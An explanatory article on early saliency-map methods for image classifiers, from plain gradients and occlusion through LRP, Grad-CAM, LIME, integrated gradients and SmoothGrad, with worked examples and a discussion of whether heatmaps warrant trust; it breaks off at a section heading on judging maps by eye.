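# Why early saliency maps for image classifiers were judged too simple a route to trust

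## Image classifiers, heatmaps and what trust would require

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "train" or "horse". A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image the same size as the photograph in which colour shows how much each pixel or region supposedly mattered to the label. A separate procedure, called an attribution method, computes the map by giving each pixel a relevance score for one output of the classifier. The map is called a post-hoc explanation because it is computed after training, for a model that was not designed to be understood.

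Heatmaps for deep neural networks date from 2013. In 2012, such a network had achieved an error rate of 16.4 per cent on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, cite those figures but complain of "little insight into the internal operation and behavior of these complex models". Most of the well-known early methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, and part of their appeal was the prospect of trust. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a retrospective from a Berlin institute that helped to develop one of the methods, an American defence research programme on explainable AI began in 2015, with greater user trust among its goals. Systematic criticism began around 2017, though no single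 study or committee settled the matter. By 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, described a clear trend of papers that used counter-examples to show that particular explanation methods misrepresented their models.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Researchers built most of the early heatmaps for convolutional networks, a kind of neural network that processes this grid in layers. In the first layer, each filter (a small square of weights) slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network then sets negative values to zero (an operation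 called ReLU) and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The next layer runs its own filters over these feature maps, so it responds to arrangements of edges, and later layers respond to arrangements of those.

The last layers combine the outputs of the earlier layers into one number per class, called the class score or logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, that produced 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet class. Training on 1.2 million labelled images adjusted the network's weights until the right class tended to get the highest score, though the top guess was still wrong on 39.7 per cent of the validation images.

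A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. Take a network with three classes and scores of 6 for "train", 4 for "tram" and 1 for "bus". The probability of "train" is about 0.88. If the score for "tram" drops to 2 and nothing else changes, the probability of "train" rises to about 0.98, although the network has found no new evidence of a train. Simonyan and colleagues worked with the raw scores for this reason, since a class can gain probability merely because its rivals lose.

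Reading the weights is enough to explain a very simple classifier, such as one whose score is linear in the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Here $I$ is the image written as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b_c$ is a constant. Each pixel has one weight, and the size of that weight gives the pixel's importance for the class in every image. A deep network has no such list. For example, a single unit might compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ from two inputs. When $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 1, a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 3, the same increase does nothing. The weights are identical in both cases, so the weights alone don't determine whether $x_1$ mattered. A real network stacks many such units. The final layer of Simonyan and colleagues' network alone has about four million weights (4,096 inputs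 to each of 1,000 scores), none of them labelled with a concept such as "rail". Attribution methods try to produce a list similar to the linear model's, but for one image at a time.

### A train and its rails

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) includes a good example of a heatmap. The network recognises 20 kinds of object. Since one photograph may contain both a horse and a train, the network computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each class, without softmax, and an object counts as detected when its score passes a threshold. In the example, the network correctly labels a photograph of a train. Red marks pixels that counted in favour of "train", and blue marks pixels that counted against it. The red follows the lines of the rails underneath the train.

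Taken literally, the map means only that, for this network, this photograph and this class, the pixels along the rails contributed more to the score than most others did. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the common way to test such a claim, which is to erase the parts with the highest relevance and check whether the decision changes. Painting out the rails should lower the score for "train". But the colours don't show whether rails alone would be enough for the label, or whether the network would miss a locomotive in a museum hall. Alqaraawi and colleagues offer only "a possible interpretation", that the network has learned to recognise trains when rails are present. They pair the example with a photograph that the network wrongly labelled "train", where the red lies on edges that only look like rails.

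The interpretation is at least realistic. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, point out that when trains nearly always appear on tracks, whole-image labels do not contain the information needed to tell the two apart. A network that uses the tracks is doing what its training rewarded. They grouped a network's internal features by similarity and had a person inspect the groups. For 182 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, at least one group belonged to something other than the object, such as the snow around a snowmobile. A feature that goes with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the class is a spurious cue. Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) describes a system, apparently not a deep network, that had won several international competitions while assigning pictures with rails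 to the class "train".

The word "saliency" also has an older use. In vision research, a saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers can check it against eye-tracker recordings. Neural networks now make such predictions too, and they are also hard to interpret. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) is about interpreting these networks, not about heatmaps that explain a classifier. A neighbouring field uses the term for pictures that separate a prominent object from its background. *Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of saliency map with a classifier's heatmap, which it calls a "localization map". The paper notes that the heatmap tends to spread from the train onto the railroad, and it uses the saliency map to assign the railroad to the background. From here on, "saliency map" means only a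 map that explains a classifier.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a red streak along the rails should make anyone trust the classifier depends on what trust is. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had usable definitions well before deep learning. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a physician accepting a diagnostic system's predictions, an example from *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and still lack the time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted predictions therefore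 measure different things.

Lee and See argue for calibration, which means that a person's trust should match the machine's actual capability, so more trust is not always better. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With a classifier, the main danger is usually overreliance, which means accepting its output when it is wrong.

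Users can come to trust a classifier more without getting better at judging its labels. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. Without heatmaps, a user accepts 70 of the correct labels and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With heatmaps, she accepts 78 correct labels and 18 wrong ones. She now accepts 96 labels, up from 80, and a survey might well record that she trusts the system more. But she still judges 80 of the 100 labels correctly, and her overreliance, the share of wrong labels she accepts, has risen from half to nine tenths.

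A published accuracy figure can calibrate trust on average. A heatmap would have to add what Lee and See call specificity, meaning trust that follows the system's capability in a particular function or situation instead of its long-run record. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a classifier that is right half the time on a two-way choice. If its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, a user can trust the classifier where it is reliable, even though its accuracy has not changed.

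They also distinguish a model's trustworthiness from a person's trust in it, which is warranted only if the trustworthiness causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface, which would stay the same even if the model were damaged. An attractive heatmap could have the same effect. To check whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Trust also involves risk by their definition, so asking people whether they trust a model on a task with nothing at stake measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

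### Faithful maps and convincing maps

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They write about language systems, but the terms also apply to images. In the train example, a map that highlighted the locomotive would look right to almost everyone. If the network in fact depends on the rails, that map would be plausible but unfaithful, and the odd-looking map with red rails would be the faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, as when a judge takes one for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending.

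So nobody can confirm that a heatmap is faithful to the model by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the map would not need it. Good results from users do not confirm it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand perfect faithfulness, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counter-example.

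### The three links

For a heatmap to produce calibrated trust by way of understanding, three things have to go right:

1. The map must reflect what the model computes.
2. The person must read the map correctly.
3. The reading must change trust or decisions in the right direction.

In the train example, a user who reads the heatmap correctly would conclude something like "this network relies on rails". A tempting but wrong conclusion is "this network has found the train". The correct reading should make the user more suspicious when the network reports a train on what might be an empty track. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues support the need for all three, arguing that explaining a model does not in itself create trust in its reasoning. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning, and that reasoning has to match what the user already considers sound. A layperson who doesn't know what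 sound reasoning looks like in an expert task can't gain this kind of trust, however simple the model.

The evidence on heatmaps tests different parts of this chain. Mathematical proofs and computational tests on trained networks check whether the map reflects the model, and they need no human subjects. The conceptual argument concerns whether even a faithful map contains enough for a person to read the model's reasons from it. Some experiments test this reading directly by having people predict the model's output for a new image, a task known as forward simulation, or find a fault in the model, though people may also fail at these tasks because the map was unfaithful. Experiments on trust and decisions, with lay users or clinicians, test the end of the chain. A lack of benefit there does not by itself show which step failed, and the highlighted commas are a reason not to credit any benefit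 to faithfulness.

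## How the early methods assign relevance to pixels

Whether a heatmap reflects what a classifier computes depends on what its numbers measure, and the early methods measure different things. Some compute a derivative, some divide up the class score, and others cover parts of the photograph and record how the output changes. Most were introduced with a criticism of an earlier method, so it is convenient to explain them in the order they appeared, with small exceptions.

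### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from the linear classifier, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular photograph a linear function approximates it. If $I_0$ is the photograph and $I$ is a slightly altered copy, then

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

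The list $w$ is the gradient of the class score. For each colour value of each pixel, it holds the rate at which the score changes as that value increases and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working back through the network from the class score to the pixels, multiplying by the derivative of one layer at a time. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay unchanged, and a single backward pass yields the whole map.

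Each pixel of a colour photograph has three derivatives, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ is the channel. If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel gets 0.7. The map therefore doesn't distinguish a pixel that would raise the score by becoming brighter from one that would lower it.

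Simonyan and colleagues describe the bright pixels in the map as those that need to change least to affect the score most. For small changes, this follows from the meaning of a derivative. They also expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is a guess about how trained networks behave and would be wrong for a network that recognised trains by their rails.

The restriction to small changes causes trouble when an output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

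$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

A one-pixel network takes the pixel's brightness $x$ as input, with 0 for black. Its output equals $x$ between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the pixel counts as unimportant, although blackening it would cut the output from 1 to 0. At $x = 0.5$ the gradient is 1, although blackening the pixel would lower the output by only 0.5.

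### Occlusion

A large change gets round the flat part of the curve. Zeiler and Fergus made such changes in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which came out about a month before Simonyan and colleagues' paper. They wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object itself or only uses its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If $I^{(p)}$ is the photograph with the square at position $p$, the relevance of that position is the drop in probability:

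$$R_p = P_c(I) - P_c(I^{(p)})$$

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability instead of the drop, so low values mark the important regions in their maps.

In the one-pixel network, covering the pixel means replacing its value with 0. At $x = 2$ the output falls from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives the pixel a relevance of 1, whereas the gradient gave 0. At $x = 0.5$ the relevance is 0.5.

One photograph in the paper shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". Another photograph shows a car with lettering. The strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct label fell most when the square covered a wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't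 show that the label depends on it, which is a good reason to test the output directly.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, but the network has to run again for every position of the square. A square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time across a photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 625 positions. The size of the square also limits how fine the map can be. Zeiler and Fergus recorded probabilities, not class scores, so the softmax problem applies here too. Covering the ball might raise the probability of "Pomeranian" only because it lowers the score of a rival class.

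Sundararajan and colleagues point out that altering pixels may lower the score simply because the network was not trained on such unnatural images, rather than because those pixels were relevant. Occlusion can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If either of two wheels is enough for the label "car", covering only one does not change the score, so each wheel gets a relevance of zero.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

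The other method in Zeiler and Fergus's paper, the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), traces the activity of a single unit in any convolutional layer back to the pixels. Researchers could already display first-layer filters as small pictures, because those filters act directly on pixels, but they had few ways to see what later layers responded to.

To use a DeconvNet, a researcher runs the photograph through the classifier, picks one activation and sets all the others in that layer to zero. The DeconvNet then undoes the classifier's operations layer by layer in reverse. Where the classifier kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood, the DeconvNet puts the signal back at that value's position, which the forward run recorded in a "switch". It then sets negative values to zero and applies the classifier's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The resulting pixel pattern resembles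 a small piece of the original photograph.

Simonyan and colleagues compared the DeconvNet with backpropagation and found that the two differ only in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU. Let $x$ be the ReLU's input on the forward pass and $r$ the signal that reaches it on the backward pass. Backpropagation passes $r$ on if $x$ is positive, while the DeconvNet passes $r$ on if $r$ itself is positive, regardless of $x$.

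Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into a limit of the DeconvNet when they built a network without the largest-value step, which is known as max-pooling. Such a network has no switches, and for its higher layers the DeconvNet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, passes the signal on only if both conditions hold:

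| Method | Signal that continues downwards |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $r$ if $x > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | $r$ if $r > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | $r$ if $x > 0$ and $r > 0$, otherwise 0 |

The pictures were sharp with or without switches. Springenberg and colleagues justify the extra condition by saying that negative signals belong to neurons that decrease the activation being visualised. They also note that the result is not a true gradient.

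The one-pixel network at $x = 0.5$ shows what is lost by discarding negative signals. The output is 1 minus the ReLU, so the signal that reaches the ReLU from above is −1. Backpropagation passes it on, because the value that entered the ReLU was positive ($1 - 0.5 = 0.5$), and multiplies it by −1, the slope of $1 - x$. The gradient is therefore 1. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 because it is negative, so the pixel gets 0, even though brightening it raises the output by shrinking the ReLU term that is subtracted from 1. Neither guided backpropagation nor the DeconvNet can detect this kind of influence. Both also give 0 at $x = 2$, so they don't solve the flat-curve problem for this function either.

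### Layer-wise relevance propagation

All the gradient-based maps so far measure sensitivity, which differs from contribution even in a linear classifier. If the score is a sum of terms $w_p x_p$, the gradient for pixel $p$ is $w_p$, whatever the pixel's value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) objects that if $x_p$ stands for the presence of some feature, that feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. The product $w_p x_p$ takes both into account.

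Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, extends this product to deep networks. It comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a group centred on Fraunhofer HHI and other Berlin institutions. The class score becomes the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, and so on until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total must stay the same from layer to layer, which is the conservation rule:

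$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = S_c$$

In the basic version, a neuron $j$ divides its relevance in proportion to what each input $i$ contributed on the forward run:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 4 and two inputs, both with the value 1, whose weights are 3 and 1, the contributions are 3 and 1. These sum to 4, so the inputs receive relevances of 3 and 1. If the second input were 0, it would receive no relevance, however large its weight. LRP doesn't use gradients, as *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) notes, but it needs the weights and activations of every layer. Relevances can be positive or negative, so the map can show evidence for and against the class.

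The basic rule breaks down when contributions nearly cancel. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) attributes this to the sum in the denominator, which can approach zero. Suppose the weights are 3 and −2.9 and the inputs are again 1. The contributions add to only 0.1, so a relevance of 4 splits into 120 and −116. These still sum to 4, so conservation holds, but both are far larger in magnitude than the relevance being split.

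Bach and colleagues' method therefore comes with two other rules. One adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the example gives about 10.9 and −10.5. These are tamer, but they add up to 0.36, so most of the original 4 has vanished. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) acknowledges this loss of conservation. The other rule, called the alpha-beta rule, treats positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

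$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \left(\alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

A common choice is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ (some papers reverse the sign of $\beta$ and write the condition as $\alpha - \beta = 1$). The two inputs now receive 8 and −4, which again add up to 4.

So the conservation rule does not determine what the map looks like. A split into 120 and −116 satisfies it, and so does a split into 8 and −4. Choosing between the rules therefore requires another criterion. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* recommends the values 2 and 1, in its own sign convention, partly because they had produced "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". Those qualities can make a map plausible, but they have no obvious bearing on whether it is faithful. In 2025,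 *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* still described the main drawback of these variants as the need to tune the parameters, or mix the rules, for each dataset.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation makes crisp maps, but its maps for two different classes can look almost the same. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" are nearly identical. Such maps can't explain why the network scores one class higher than the other.

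Class activation mapping, or CAM, trades fine detail for a clear link to the class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that the convolutional layers retain information about where things are in the photograph. The fully connected layers that usually follow, in which every unit receives input from every position, lose this information. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling, which condenses each of the last feature maps into one number, and a single layer of weights that turns these numbers into class scores.

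Let $f_k(p)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $p$, and let $w_{ck}$ be the weight that links feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant factor, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck} \sum_p f_k(p) = \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad M_c(p) = \sum_k w_{ck}\, f_k(p)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score is also a sum over positions, and $M_c(p)$ is the amount that position $p$ adds. This makes CAM unusually easy to interpret, because its map breaks the class score down by position in the last feature maps. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below.

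The last feature maps are small, with 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 positions. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each of 14 columns covers a strip 16 pixels wide. Stretching the grid to the size of the photograph produces the smooth blobs typical of these maps. The method also requires a network with the right structure. Zhou and colleagues altered and retrained several well-known networks to meet this requirement, which in most cases made classification 1 to 2 percentage points worse. Strictly speaking, the map then explains the altered network, not the original.

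Grad-CAM removes the need for retraining. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, $A^k$, and computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every value in them. It then averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions of each feature map to get one weight per map, or channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

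Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. The weighted sum is 1.4 at a position where their values are 4 and 2. It is −1 where the values are 1 and 5, and the final ReLU turns that into 0. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only features with a positive influence on the class, and they took negative regions to belong to other objects. Maps made without it sometimes spread beyond the chosen class. But because of the ReLU, the user can't tell whether a blank area contains strong evidence against the class or no evidence at all.

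For a network that meets CAM's requirements, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the final ReLU. For other networks, the averaged gradient only approximates what the later layers do with a channel, and the class score is no longer an exact sum over positions. But Grad-CAM works on many kinds of convolutional network, including those that caption pictures or answer questions about them.

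Selvaraju and colleagues also wanted to recover the fine detail, because a blob over the cat doesn't show what makes it a tiger cat. They enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, shows the stripes and the pointed ears. But this detail comes from guided backpropagation, which produced nearly the same picture for the dog. Grad-CAM only determines which part of that picture stays visible.

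### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) preceded Grad-CAM by some months. Like occlusion, it needs only the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work for any classifier, including future ones. They also wanted short explanations, because no user can take in hundreds or thousands of separate weights. Their aim, as the title suggests, was trust, and they tried the method on users.

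For a photograph, LIME works as follows:

1. A standard algorithm cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. LIME makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the classifier's probability for the chosen class on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
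4. It fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are present, and it allows only a fixed number $K$ of superpixels to have non-zero weights.

If $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that marks which superpixels are present, the fit looks for weights $w$ that make the following error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

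Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original photograph $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls as $D$ grows. The heatmap highlights the superpixels with positive weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used $K = 10$ to explain labels from Google's Inception network, and each explanation took around ten minutes.

LIME can detect cues that have substitutes, which occlusion misses, because it greys out several superpixels at once. But its linear model cannot represent how two cues combine. Suppose a photograph has two superpixels, a locomotive and rails, all four possible copies count equally, and the fit includes a constant. In one network, the probability of "train" is 0.9 if both parts are present and 0.1 otherwise. In another, it is 0.9 if at least one part is present and 0.1 if neither is. The best linear fit gives each part a weight of 0.4 in both cases, so the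 heatmaps are identical, although the first network requires both cues and the second requires only one. Occlusion distinguishes the networks because it gives each part a relevance of 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second.

Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is very non-linear near the photograph. They suggested measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and showing the user the result. This would help in the example, where the linear model misses every output by 0.2. They also noted that if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no selection of superpixels can explain the label, however well the linear model fits, because the tone is everywhere.

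### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues were unhappy with how researchers had judged heatmaps. A strange map might come from a flawed network, from the unnatural images used to test it, or from a flawed attribution method, and they found no experiment that could tell these causes apart. So they listed properties that a good method should have and looked for a method that had them.

Their requirements use a baseline image, which represents the absence of evidence. For photographs, they recommend a black image. One requirement, called sensitivity, is that if the photograph and the baseline differ in a single feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must receive some relevance. The plain gradient violates this in the one-pixel network at $x = 2$. Another requirement is that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same map,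 even if their internal wiring differs. Gradients meet this requirement, but LRP does not.

Integrated gradients meets both. The method moves from the baseline $x'$ to the photograph $x$ in a straight line, which for a black baseline means gradually turning up the brightness. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the total for each pixel by how far that pixel has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

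In the one-pixel network with a baseline of 0 and $x = 2$, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the same result as occlusion. At $x = 0.5$, the slope is 1 along the whole path, so the result is 0.5.

These results equal the change in output between the baseline and the input, and that holds generally. For any number of pixels, the relevances add up to the difference between the two outputs:

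$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It resembles LRP's conservation rule, except that the relevances add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, not to the output itself. Software approximates the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps. Users can check the approximation by adding up the relevances, and should take more steps if the total isn't close to that difference.

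Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both baselines at 0 and inputs of 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point of the path. A rival method from economics averages over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value, and it assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other "seems somewhat subjective", but they argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work found counter-examples to the original claims of uniqueness, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the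 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, offered repaired versions.

The baseline matters just as much. If it had been 1 instead of 0 in the one-pixel network, the relevance at $x = 2$ would have been 0, because the output is 1 at both ends of the path. With a black baseline, a black pixel doesn't change along the path, so the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero and the pixel can never receive any relevance. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which discusses multiplication by pixel values in general, gives the example of a black ball on a white background. The map will never highlight the ball, even if the network recognises it.

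### SmoothGrad and the choice of colours

Maps of the plain gradient tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the whole photograph. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient changes sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they conceded that the scattered pixels could really be central to the network's decisions. To test their suspicion, they moved in small steps from one photograph to another that looked the same to a human and received the same correct label at every step. The derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way.

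If so, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than the value at one point. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph $I$, computes the gradient map $g$, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\bar{g}(I) = \frac{g(I + \epsilon_1) + g(I + \epsilon_2) + \dots + g(I + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.

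Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies of the image improved the maps little. They chose these settings by eye because nobody had a correct map to compare them with. The same averaging also works with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation.

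Averaging makes the map a little less local, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the flat curve. In the one-pixel network at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 practically never brings the pixel below 1, so the averaged gradient is still 0. At $x = 1.1$, the noise brings about 16 per cent of the copies below 1, so the averaged gradient is about 0.16, while the plain gradient is 0. The noise can also introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, and attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

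What a viewer sees depends partly on how the numbers are turned into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, which can make a map almost entirely black unless the software caps the highest values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Whether to keep the gradients' signs depends on the images. For white digits on black, a positive gradient means evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs, the sign often depends only on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background, and maps without signs looked clearer. Multiplying the gradient by the photograph makes the map sharper still, but a sharp edge may then come from the photograph rather than the gradient.

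### What "important" means in each method

Two correct maps of the same photograph can therefore disagree. Integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns the black ball exactly zero, but occlusion may rank it as the most important region, since a grey square hides its outline. The pixel in the one-pixel network at $x = 2$ receives 0 or 1 depending on the method, and both values are correct because the methods measure different quantities. To read a heatmap correctly, users have to know which quantity it shows, and they can't tell this from the colours.

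| Method | What it needs from the model | Resolution | Question that the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One backward pass | Single pixels | How fast would the class score change if this pixel changed very slightly? |
| Occlusion | Outputs only, one run per position of the square | Size of the square | How much probability does the class lose when a grey square covers this region? |
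| DeconvNet | Filters and pooling switches | Single pixels | Which pattern in the photograph activated this unit, if only positive signals travel back? |
| Guided backpropagation | One backward pass with a changed ReLU rule | Single pixels | How strongly does this pixel affect the output, leaving out every negative signal on the way back? |
| LRP | Weights and activations of all layers | Single pixels | What share of the class score does the chosen rule pass down to this pixel? |
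| CAM | Global average pooling before the last layer, often after retraining | About 14 × 14 cells | How much does this cell add to the class score? |
| Grad-CAM | Last feature maps and their gradients | About 14 × 14 cells | How strongly does this cell show features that tend to raise the class score? |
| LIME | Outputs only, many runs | Superpixels | What weight does this patch have in a simple linear imitation of the classifier? |
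| Integrated gradients | Gradients at 20 to 300 points, and a baseline image | Single pixels | How much of the change in output from baseline to photograph falls to this pixel? |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients for about 50 noisy copies | Single pixels | How fast would the class score change with this pixel, on average over similar images? |

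## The evidence offered in the founding papers

Most of the papers that introduced these methods argued for them with example photographs and their saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues, who proposed SmoothGrad, explained that "there is no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation". They had no correct maps for comparison, so they judged the maps by eye, as they believed earlier papers had done.

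### Judging maps by eye

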